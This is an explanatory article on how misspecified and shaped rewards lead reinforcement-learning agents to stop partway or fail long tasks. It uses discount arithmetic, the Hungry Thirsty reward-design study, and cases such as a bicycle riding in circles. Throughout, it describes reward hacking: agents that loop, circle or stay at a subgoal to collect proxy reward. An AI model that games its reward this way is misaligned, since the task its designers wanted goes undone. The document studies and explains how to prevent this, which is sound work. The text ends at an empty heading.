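# How misspecified rewards make agents fail long tasks or stop partway

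## Rewards, discounting and why the length of a task matters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train players of video games, controllers for robots and, more recently, language models that carry out long tasks on a computer. The designer writes a rule that scores the agent's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its score. A rule that looks sensible can still give its highest score to an agent that fails the task or stops halfway, and this happens more easily as tasks get longer.

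At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and picks an action. Its policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. After each action, the surroundings move to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number computed by the designer's scoring rule, called the reward function. An episode is a run from a starting state until the agent reaches a terminal state, such as checkmate or a crash, or time runs out.

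### Return, discount factor, effective horizon

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms discount that sum, so that later rewards count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in simplified notation reads

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode has no end: a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). The same expression serves as a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still weigh in the agent's choices, the effective horizon:

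H = 1/(1 − γ)

A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the total discount weight. For γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 1 per cent, this is 459 steps. Knox converts such figures into time in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Autonomous driving software often makes ten decisions a second. At that rate and γ = 0.99, a reward shrinks to a tenth of its value 22.9 seconds ahead and to a hundredth 45.8 seconds ahead, so a collision one minute away has almost no influence on what the car does now.

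The choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe a fork where the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 four steps later. At γ = 0.4 the right branch is worth 5.12, so the agent should go left; at γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5, so the agent should go right. They also trained agents to collect 40 items scattered over a grid. As the items were placed further apart, the best-performing discount factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969, which doubles the effective horizon from about 16 steps to about 32. No discount factor suits every task because, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes, any effective horizon is too short for some task.

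Setting γ to 1, or very near it, makes learning less stable in practice, although it would seem to remove the problem. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that practitioners who train neural networks lower the discount factor for this reason even when the objective has no discount, and Knox reports that the papers he has seen usually keep it at or below 0.99. Long tasks need a value much closer to 1. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers episodes that give a reward of 1 on success and then end, so that success at step T is worth γ^T. Setting γ to at least (1 − ξ)^(1/H) is enough to keep the resulting distortion within a fraction ξ over as many as H steps. For a limit of 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, that means a γ of about 0.99995.

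### The true objective and its proxy

The true objective is what the designer wants done, whether or not anybody has written it down. The proxy reward is the reward function that trains the agent. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction by separating the task itself from the reward, which is only a way to express the task to an agent.

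The optimal policy is the behaviour with the highest expected return for a given reward function and discount factor. A proxy reward is misspecified when the optimal policy under it does badly on the true objective. An agent is reward hacking when it earns high proxy reward in a way that does not serve the true objective. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues use the title term for this behaviour. Their examples include a boat in a racing game that circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing the course.

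Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it and the true reward rank in opposite orders. For example, a robot might clean a house where a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true ranking of two sets of rooms, so it counts as unhackable. But the robot can still earn the full proxy reward while leaving the kitchen dirty.

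*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines a reward function as misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies violates something the designer expects. This definition covers this robot's reward function, and it is the more useful one for agents that stop partway, since an agent with nothing to gain from the last room may well skip it.

In task failure, the agent does something that defeats the task, such as crashing or losing the game. In partial completion, it reaches one or more subgoals (states that are useful only because they lead to the goal) and then stops, loops or quits. Knox illustrates task failure with a reward of +1 for each stretch of road covered and −1 for a collision. A car that crashes after four stretches earns 3, while a car that stays parked earns 0, although anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and his co-authors were able to make this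 comparison for nine published reward functions for autonomous driving, and seven of them gave the crash the higher return.

### Why designers pay for progress at all

A sparse reward, which is given only for success, looks the safest, but an untrained agent may never receive it. If a task requires the right choice between two actions twenty times in a row, an agent that chooses at random will succeed about once in a million episodes. With fifty choices, it will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ episodes, so in practice every episode returns zero. The rewards then give the training algorithm no basis for favouring one attempt over another, and the agent learns nothing.

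Dense rewards, which the agent receives at many steps, are the usual answer. They are often shaping rewards, which the designer adds for intermediate progress to speed up learning. Abel and colleagues, following earlier work, describe two roles for reward: defining the task and laying "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. Problems arise when one number serves both roles. Knox reviewed 19 papers on autonomous driving and found that 13 used shaping. Eight of those 13 gave enough detail for a full examination, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping reward from the true one.

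*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some starting policy visits. Subgoal rewards look right because, among a beginner's clumsy attempts, those that reach a subgoal are better than those that don't, so rewarding the subgoal favours the better attempts. Training then changes the agent's behaviour, and the correlation may not hold for the new behaviour.

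### Staying or finishing

Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 0.1 for each step it stays at a subgoal and a single reward of 20 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. Once at the subgoal, the agent can either stay there forever or move on to the goal, and it receives no reward on the way.

With γ = 0.99, staying earns 0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Finishing from k steps away earns 20 × 0.99^k.

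| Steps from subgoal to goal | Value of finishing | Value of staying | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.6 | 10 | finish |
| 50 | 12.1 | 10 | finish |
| 68 | 10.1 | 10 | finish |
| 100 | 7.3 | 10 | stay |
| 200 | 2.7 | 10 | stay |

The reward function is the same in every row, so a designer who tried it only on the 50-step task would see nothing wrong, and the agent would then fail the 100-step task. The optimal agent leaves immediately if leaving is worthwhile and otherwise never leaves. If it stays n steps and then finishes, its return is 10(1 − γⁿ) + γⁿ × (the value of finishing). This is a weighted average of the returns from staying forever and from leaving now, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two.

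Moving the discount factor closer to 1 does not help, because it raises the value of staying more than the value of finishing. At γ = 0.999, the value of finishing from 100 steps away rises to 18.1, but the value of staying rises to 100. Lowering the factor does not help either, because the value of the distant goal then falls faster than the value of the small rewards. Finishing from k steps away is better only if γ^k × (1 − γ) exceeds 0.005, and no discount factor meets that condition when k is 74 or more. The problem is that the agent is rewarded for time spent at the subgoal. If the designer had given the 0.1 only once, on first arrival, finishing would be optimal at any distance.

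The effect also occurs without discounting. With γ = 1 and a time limit, staying earns more than finishing when more than 200 steps remain. *ViStep-RL* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that verify pieces of evidence and then answer a question, where the reward at each step equals the total progress so far. If the answer accounts for a quarter of that total, an agent that verifies all the evidence in the first step and then waits without answering earns 7.5 over ten steps. An agent that advances evenly and answers at the last step earns 5.5, and the gap grows with the length of the episode.

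In tasks with no time limit or discounting, where each action has a fixed result, a loop is a path that returns to its starting state. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) states that if any loop in such a task has positive total reward, the optimal policy never ends the episode. A reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for any other step creates such a loop, because the agent can step back and forth and collect 1 each time.

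Anyone who inspects a reward one step at a time can easily miss these errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for instance, describes reward hacking as occurring in states and actions where the proxy reward far exceeds the true one. At the subgoal above, the excess is 0.1 per step, or 0.5% of the reward for finishing, and it does harm only when added up over many steps.

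Discounting can also make an agent fail a task that has no subgoal reward. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes an agent that minimises cost, instead of maximising reward, on a line of six positions with the goal at the far end. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a cycle that never reaches it costs 1 per step forever. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 in total and cycling costs an infinite amount. At a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and cycling costs only 10, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. A higher discount factor does help in this case, because at 0.95 reaching the goal costs 13.1 and cycling costs 20.

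### Misspecification or learning failure

When an agent stops at the subgoal and stays there, its behaviour alone doesn't show what went wrong. If the goal is 50 steps away, the reward favours finishing by 12.1 to 10, so staying is a learning failure. The agent either has not found the better behaviour, perhaps because it never reached the goal in training, or cannot carry it out. More exploration or longer training may fix this. If the goal is 100 steps away, the reward favours staying at the subgoal, and more exploration or training would only make the agent stay there more reliably.

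One can test whether a failure comes from the reward or from learning by working out what the optimal policy under the proxy reward would do. If that policy would finish the task, the failure comes from learning; if it would stay, loop or crash, the reward is misspecified, however well the agent has learned. The result depends on the discount factor. Knox distinguishes the problem's discount factor, by which people judge a policy, from the training algorithm's, which is often lower. An agent can be optimal under the training factor and still poor under the problem's. To explain the agent's behaviour, the test has to use the training factor, because that factor shapes what the agent learns.

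An agent's good behaviour doesn't show that its reward is correctly specified, either. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and stay closer to what the designer meant. Skalse and colleagues add that some recorded cases of reward hacking are not optimal under the proxy reward, so a better optimiser might behave differently.

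In a small simulated world, a program can compute the optimal policy. This is rarely possible for larger tasks, but a weaker check is often enough. A designer can compare the return of one run that doesn't finish the task with the return of the best run that does. If the unfinished run earns more, finishing is not optimal under that reward, however long the agent trains.

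## Experts design a reward for a small grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied reward functions that 30 people trained in reinforcement learning had written for a very simple task. They computed the optimal policies for these functions and found that more than half of the functions were wrong for at least one layout of the task.

The researchers also surveyed 24 practitioners about the reward function each had designed most recently. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, training an agent, looking at the outcome and then changing the reward. Eighteen had watched the trained agent to judge the result, and only two had scored example runs.

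### The Hungry Thirsty task

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, comes from earlier work by Singh, Lewis and Barto. An agent has 200 steps on a small square grid with some internal walls. Food is in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking ends thirst, but thirst then returns with probability 0.1 at each step, which takes ten steps on average.

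The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, so drinking is only a subgoal. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats at every step until thirst returns, and walks back to the water.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. In the order that Booth and colleagues use, they are the rewards for being

1. hungry and thirsty,
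2. hungry but not thirsty,
3. fed but thirsty,
4. fed and not thirsty.

The true objective in this notation is (0, 0, 1, 1).

Each participant had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, including the discount factor. They talked aloud as they worked, and could watch their trained agents and see plots of both the true score and the return under their own reward function. The ten participants with the best agents would each receive a $10 bonus. Seventeen of the 30 were PhD students and one was a postdoctoral researcher. The rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates, so "expert" here means somebody who has studied or used the method, possibly without years of practice.

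Every available algorithm could learn the task from the reward (0, 0, 1, 1), but 97% of the participants added shaping rewards, usually a reward for not being thirsty or a penalty for being hungry.

### How the researchers tested validity

Booth and colleagues checked the submitted reward functions with value iteration, a procedure that computes an optimal policy from the full rules of a task. It starts with a guess at each state's value, which is the return an agent can expect from there. It then replaces each value with the highest total that any action gives when the immediate reward is added to γ times the expected value of the next state. It repeats this until the values hardly change, and the best action in each state then gives the optimal policy. Value iteration takes little computation for Hungry Thirsty because a 4 × 4 grid has only 64 states (16 cells times four combinations of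 hunger and thirst).

For each layout, the researchers ran value iteration once with the true objective and γ = 0.99, and once with the participant's reward function and discount factor. They then ran both policies for 100 episodes and counted the steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. They considered the reward function valid for that layout if the counts matched. Because no agent has to learn, a failure can't be due to poor learning.

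The first 12 participants worked on a 6 × 6 grid. They struggled, and the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

| Grid | Steps between food and water | Valid reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 3 (nearest) | 15 of 18 |
| 4 × 4 | 9 (farthest) | 10 of 18 |
| 6 × 6 | 5 (nearest) | 10 of 12 |
| 6 × 6 | 16 (farthest) | 4 of 12 |

Across both grids, 83% of the reward functions were valid when food and water were close together, and 47% were valid when they were as far apart as possible. So at least 11 reward functions worked in the near layout but failed in the far one, even though their four numbers and the discount factor stayed the same. Comparing the two grids gives weaker evidence, because the groups are small and contain different people.

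Participants using trial and error could easily miss this kind of mistake. The notebook placed food and water in random corners each time a participant trained an agent, and eight of the 12 possible placements are in adjacent corners. Someone who trained only three agents, the required minimum, had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

### A reward for drinking for ever

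Participant P25 submitted the reward (−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0). Booth and colleagues report that the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though the agent earns most when it is fed and not thirsty and loses most when it is hungry and thirsty.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that keeps drinking is always hungry but never thirsty, so it earns 0.3 per step. The alternative is to make repeated trips to the food. Suppose that the agent turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, wherever it is. Ten steps pass on average before that happens. If the food is d steps away, the agent spends on average

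u = 10 × (1 − 0.9^d)

of those ten steps walking out, and the other 10 − u eating. It earns 0.3 for each step out and 1 for each step of eating. The walk back takes as long as the walk out, and each step of it costs 1, because the agent is now both hungry and thirsty. The average reward per step is then

(0.3u + (10 − u) − u) / (10 + u)

At a distance of 3 steps, u is 2.71 and the average is 0.42, which is better than staying. At 9 steps, u is 6.13 and the average is −0.03, which is far worse.

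This estimate leaves out discounting, the step the agent needs to drink, and the lower reward on the step when the agent becomes thirsty. Including the last two lowers the averages to 0.32 and −0.08. The table gives this fuller estimate for P25's reward function and three others. The estimate assumes that a drink always removes the agent's thirst for that step.

| Reward function | Staying at the water | Trips to food 3 steps away | Trips to food 9 steps away |
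|---|---|---|---|
| P25: (−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1) | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| P23: (−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Singh, Lewis and Barto: (−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| True objective: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

When the food is nine steps away, an agent with P25's reward function collects about 60 over an episode if it never leaves the water, and loses about 17 if it does the task properly. When the food is three steps away, the two behaviours earn almost the same reward, and small details of the simulation could determine which earns more. Booth and colleagues don't say which layout their statement about P25 refers to.

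They report that participant P23's reward function is valid when food and water are close, but that in the farthest layout the optimal agent stays hungry but not thirsty. The estimate agrees. The reward function in the third row also favours drinking, since the penalty for being hungry is 0.01 without thirst and 0.05 with it. But staying at the water never gives a positive reward, so travelling between food and water is still better at both distances.

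The penalty of 1 for being hungry and thirsty causes much of the failure in P25's case. An agent that has drunk once meets this state mainly on the way back from a trip, so the penalty lowers the reward for every trip, even though it seems to encourage solving the task. If P25 had set it to 0, trips to food nine steps away would have yielded a reward of about 0.31 per step, slightly more than staying. Another participant, P5, noticed this effect during the session and decided that the penalty was too large.

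### Ranking the states

Booth and colleagues studied how participants chose their numbers by analysing what they said while working. Most (83%) ranked the four states from best to worst and assigned rewards in that order. P25, for example, reasoned that being fed and not thirsty is best and gets 1, that being free of thirst is better than being free of hunger, and that being hungry and thirsty is worst and gets −1.

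Such a ranking leaves out how long the agent spends in each state and which states it must pass through to reach another. If P25 had given 3 instead of 1 for being fed and not thirsty, the ranking would have been the same. But trips to food nine steps away would have earned about 0.32 per step, compared with 0.30 at the water, so the optimal agent would have made those trips.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. One of them, P23, warned that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but wrote a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. To avoid the problem, P23 also needed to work out how large the reward could safely be.

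Booth and colleagues think the invalid reward functions came mainly from this failure to consider how reward accumulates. The arithmetic supports them, but ranking the states doesn't always produce an invalid reward function. About 25 participants ranked the states and 14 submitted a reward function that was valid even in the farthest layout, so at least nine must have done both. An earlier study by Knox and Stone found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving them feedback.

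### When the discount factor or the algorithm changes

A reward function can also fail because someone trains the agent with different settings. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit if it does better than some alternative under the settings the designer tried, but worse over a wider range.

To see how often this might happen, they chose each of the four rewards from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded combinations that obviously favour staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return for every action in every state. They repeated this for discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and scored each reward function by the number of steps without hunger over all 2,000 training episodes.

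The rankings of the reward functions at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated. Their Kendall's tau correlation was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Ignoring ties, the two rankings put about 53.5% of pairs of reward functions in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance.

One reward function, (−1, −1, −1, 0.1), works at γ = 0.8 but fails at γ = 0.99. In 1,000 further training runs, agents trained with it averaged between 43 and 51 steps without hunger per episode at γ = 0.8, but only between 2 and 10 at γ = 0.99. As Knox points out, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all runs have the same length. Adding 1 here gives (0, 0, 0, 1.1), which rewards the agent only for being fed and not thirsty, and the agent earns that reward by making the trips. The failure at 0.99 must therefore come from the learning rather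 than the reward function. A likely reason is that an agent that loses 1 at every step has a return of about −100 at γ = 0.99 but only −5 at γ = 0.8. If its estimates of the return start at zero, they must fall much further at 0.99 before they become useful.

In other cases the discount factor changes the optimal policy. The reward function (−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5) did well at γ = 0.99, where agents averaged 46 to 53 steps without hunger, but at γ = 0.5 they averaged only 1 to 9. For example, a thirsty agent might be standing at the water with food three steps away. At γ = 0.5, its return from staying thirsty forever is −0.1. Drinking and walking to the food gives about −0.19, and the later meals add only about 0.06 after discounting, for a total of about −0.13. The optimal agent therefore never drinks, and more training would not help.

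The top-ranked reward function at γ = 0.99 was (−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5). When the researchers retested it at γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, it did at least as well as the reward functions that had ranked first at those values. It doesn't depend on thirst and equals the true objective multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. But a different reward function did better when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) was higher.

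Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues took 107 reward functions that participants had tried and that were valid in easy layouts, and trained agents on them with four algorithms. The rankings of the reward functions under different algorithms were again mostly unrelated, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Agents trained on one reward function averaged 46 steps without hunger per episode with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In a repeat with 30 agents per algorithm, the averages were about 28 and 3. Both algorithms used γ = 0.99, so they had the same optimal policy, and the gap reflects how well each one learned. The drop from 46 to 28 also shows how noisy an average over ten agents can be. Such noise makes rankings look less related than they are, so the low correlations probably overstate the problem somewhat.

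Many participants had tried a better reward function than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who had tried several and whose final choice was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. P20 tried a reward function that averaged about 28 steps without hunger with DDQN, but submitted one with much larger numbers that averaged 0.2. The researchers ran these tests with their own settings, not the participants', so P20's choice may have looked better during the session. When they averaged over all three algorithms, the share of participants who had tried a better reward function than they submitted fell from 68% to 46%.

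Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and a shaped one that helps the algorithm learn. Knox adds that designers should plot the return from each during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the task return does not, the shaping has begun to mislead the agent. Some forms of shaping provably leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### Treating the reward as evidence

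Another response is to accept that designers will make such mistakes and to build agents that don't take the reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that a designer tests a reward function in certain settings and tends to choose one that produces good behaviour there. Formally, the probability that the designer writes a given proxy is proportional to

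exp(β × the true return that an agent following the proxy earns in the designer's test setting)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. An agent can turn this around with Bayes' rule to work out which true objectives are plausible, given the proxy and the setting. Where those objectives disagree, it acts cautiously.

In the paper's example, a robot's designer had only grass and dirt in mind and set no penalty for driving through lava. An agent that takes the reward literally drives straight across the lava, while a cautious agent recognises that the designer never tested the reward function on lava and goes around.

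P23's reward function fits this idea well. In the near layout, it produces the same behaviour as the true objective, so a designer who had seen only that layout might have meant either. In the far layout, the two produce different behaviour, and an agent that knew this could ask for help or choose a plan that does reasonably well under both. Booth and colleagues see such cases as support for inverse reward design, although they did not test it. The method would not help the five participants whose reward functions failed even in the nearest layout, because it assumes that the proxy works where the designer tried it. It also takes a lot of computation, because the exact calculation requires the agent to solve the planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use approximations.

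### Checking rewards against human rankings

Booth and colleagues acknowledge that studying only one task is a limitation. The task's true objective is also easy to express as a number, and their validity test needs such a number to compare a policy with.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, offer a check that needs only human judgement. Booth and Knox are among the co-authors. A person who knows the task ranks some example runs, and a program ranks the same runs by their return under the proposed reward function and discount factor. The score, which the paper calls the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, measures how far the two rankings agree, from −1 to 1. Ignoring ties, it is

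(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and Q is the number they put in opposite orders.

A single pair of runs in the far layout would reveal the error in P25's reward function. Anyone who knows the task would prefer the run with trips to the food, but the run at the water has the higher return, about 60 compared with −17. If the person ranks only runs from near layouts, the score may not reveal the mistake, just as trial and error didn't.

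The researchers tried the score on Hungry Thirsty with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between existing reward functions. Having the score raised the rate at which they chose one that trained a good agent by 41% and cut the mental effort they reported by a factor of 1.5. But choosing between reward functions is easier than writing one. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a study in which people used the score while designing rewards for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The score helped, but they still went through 40 versions of their designs.

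### Automated trial and error

Language models can now take over the trial and error of designing rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes several reward functions as code, a training algorithm produces an agent from each, and the model revises the code based on the results. In one round on a task where a robot arm presses a button, the model wrote eight reward functions that all passed the initial checks, but the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

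The study tested 30 ways of improving this loop, and only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision produced smaller and smaller gains, probably because most of the reward functions are weighted sums and the model mainly adjusts the weights.

Automation also does not settle how to judge the result. The benchmarks in the study score agents with a reference reward, which is itself a proxy that somebody had to design. In tasks where simulated humanoid robots should walk or crawl, nine of 67 trained agents earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the two human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned reference rewards comparable to those of the trained agents.

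## The bicycle that rode in circles, and a shaping rule that prevents it

An agent rewarded for moving towards a goal can circle forever if moving away is not penalized. In the best-known case, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies the shaping rewards that a designer can add to any task without changing its optimal policy.

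### Balancing, then steering

The agent had to learn to balance before it could ride anywhere. Randløv (1998) describes this stage in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight to one side. The only reward was a penalty for falling over.

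In one training run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Across 40 agents, an agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. The penalty for falling worked even though it was the only feedback, because a beginner falls constantly and so receives it often.

An agent that has just started learning almost never receives a reward for arriving at a distant goal. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) describes Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent, which used one neural network to balance and another to steer, and whose goal was 1,000 metres from the start. Randløv and Alstrøm added a shaping reward for riding towards the goal, but they "did not punish [the agent] for driving away from [it]", as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).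 The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and they note that the reward function rewarded this.

Later accounts change the details. The forum post *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes the bicycle as riding in "tiny circles", although a circle with a radius of 20 metres has a circumference of 126 metres. Other accounts place the circles around the goal.

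### Why circling pays

Suppose the agent earns 1 for every metre it gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away. It rides from the start around a circle with a radius of 20 metres, and halfway round it is 40 metres nearer the goal. The first half of the lap earns 40, and the second half returns the bicycle to the start without a penalty. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 and ends the episode. The agent can earn the same amount by riding 25 laps, or about 3.1 kilometres, and every further lap adds 40. A bonus of 1,000 for reaching the goal would only raise the number of laps needed to 50.

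The bicycle earns 2r over a lap of 2πr metres around a circle of radius r, or about 0.32 per metre whatever the circle's size. The radius of 20 to 50 metres must therefore have another cause, probably that the simulated bicycle balanced well in a steady turn of that size.

Discounting limits the total reward from circling. If the effective horizon is H metres of riding, circling forever yields about 0.32 × H, so a bonus for arriving must exceed that amount to make finishing better than circling from every distance. That threshold is about 320 for a horizon of 1,000 metres and about 3,200 for a horizon of 10,000 metres.

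Under this simplified reward, without a large enough bonus for arriving, an agent would earn more by riding most of the way to the goal and circling there than by circling at the start, because it would also collect the reward for the journey. If the real reward worked the same way, the bicycle's agent had found a rewarded behaviour but not the most rewarded one. Longer training might have moved the circles closer to the goal, but it would not have made the bicycle arrive.

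Klassen gives an even smaller example, a row of four positions with the goal at the right-hand end. The move into the goal earns 100, and all other moves earn −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each move to the right, except the move into the goal. Those moves now earn 2 and a move back earns −1, so going back and forth earns 1 each time, and without discounting the agent should never finish. If the designer had added only 1, each round trip would have earned −1 and the agent would have gone to the goal.

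Whether the mistake shows also depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Going straight to the goal | Stepping back and forth for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 103 | 51 |
| 0.999 | 106 | 501 |

A designer who tested this reward with a discount factor of 0.99 would see the agent finish the task. If the designer then raised the factor to 0.999 to prepare for a longer version of the task, the same reward would favour the loop.

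A soccer robot had a similar problem. David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. *Examples of AI's behaving badly* recounts this from what they told Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 1999 paper. Under such a reward, an agent that stands beside the ball and keeps tapping it can earn more than one that passes or shoots, since a good pass gives up the chance of many more touches. Possession is a subgoal, and the agent can collect the reward for touching the ball without limit.

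### Taking the reward back

The simplest fix for the bicycle is to subtract 1 from its reward for every metre it moves away from the goal. Without discounting, the total rewards change as follows.

| Behaviour | Reward for approach only | Reward for approach, equal charge for retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Ride straight to the goal | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ride 10 laps, then go to the goal | 1,400 | 1,000 |
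| Ride 50 laps and run out of time | 2,000 | 0 |

On each lap, the bicycle now earns 40 in reward on the way out and loses 40 on the way back, so its total reward depends only on where it starts and ends.

Ng and colleagues generalised this idea. The designer chooses a potential Φ (phi), a function that gives every state a number, usually higher for states that seem closer to success. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

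F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Adding F to any reward function leaves the optimal policies unchanged, provided that Φ is 0 wherever an episode ends.

To see why, take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away. The second bracket adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because everything between the two ends cancels and leaves

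γ^N × Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is 0 at the end of the run, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true if the run never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, because γ^N shrinks towards 0. Since −Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, shaping adds the same amount to the return of every run from that state, and the run that was best before is still the best. When the outcomes of actions are partly random, shaping still adds this amount to the return of each possible run, and so to their average return.

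Individual rewards can still look wrong. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the bicycle stands still 1,000 metres from the goal, with Φ equal to minus the distance. The extra reward is 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 at every step, even though the bicycle makes no progress. Over an endless run, the discounted total of these rewards is 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000. An agent that rides to the goal and one that circles for ever also collect a discounted total of exactly 1,000 in extra rewards, so none of the three gains an advantage over the others.

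In Klassen's row of positions, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 again add 3 to the reward for each step right, but they also subtract 3 from the reward for each step left. The agent now earns 2 for a step right and loses 4 for a step left. It therefore loses 2 on a loop of one step each way, as it did before the designer added anything to the reward.

For the soccer robot, the potential could be 1 while its team has the ball and 0 otherwise. Winning the ball then earns a reward, losing it brings a penalty of about the same size, and further touches earn nothing. The boat that circled to hit targets in a racing game had no such penalty to offset its reward, which Krakovna and colleagues cite as an example of shaping without a potential. A reward for regaining health in a game has the same flaw if there is no penalty for losing health.

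Klassen also gives the proof in terms of actions. In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking doesn't change. This holds for any policy, not only an optimal one. If an imperfect policy falls 5 short of the best possible return, it falls 5 short with shaping too. This makes the result useful in practice, because training rarely reaches the optimum.

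Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the task, the designer can't be sure that any other kind of extra reward for moving between states will preserve the optimal policy. Some other shaping rewards are harmless in particular tasks, as the bonus of 1 in Klassen's row would be, but the designer has to check each one against the details of the task, which isn't necessary for rewards based on a potential.

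### When an episode ends

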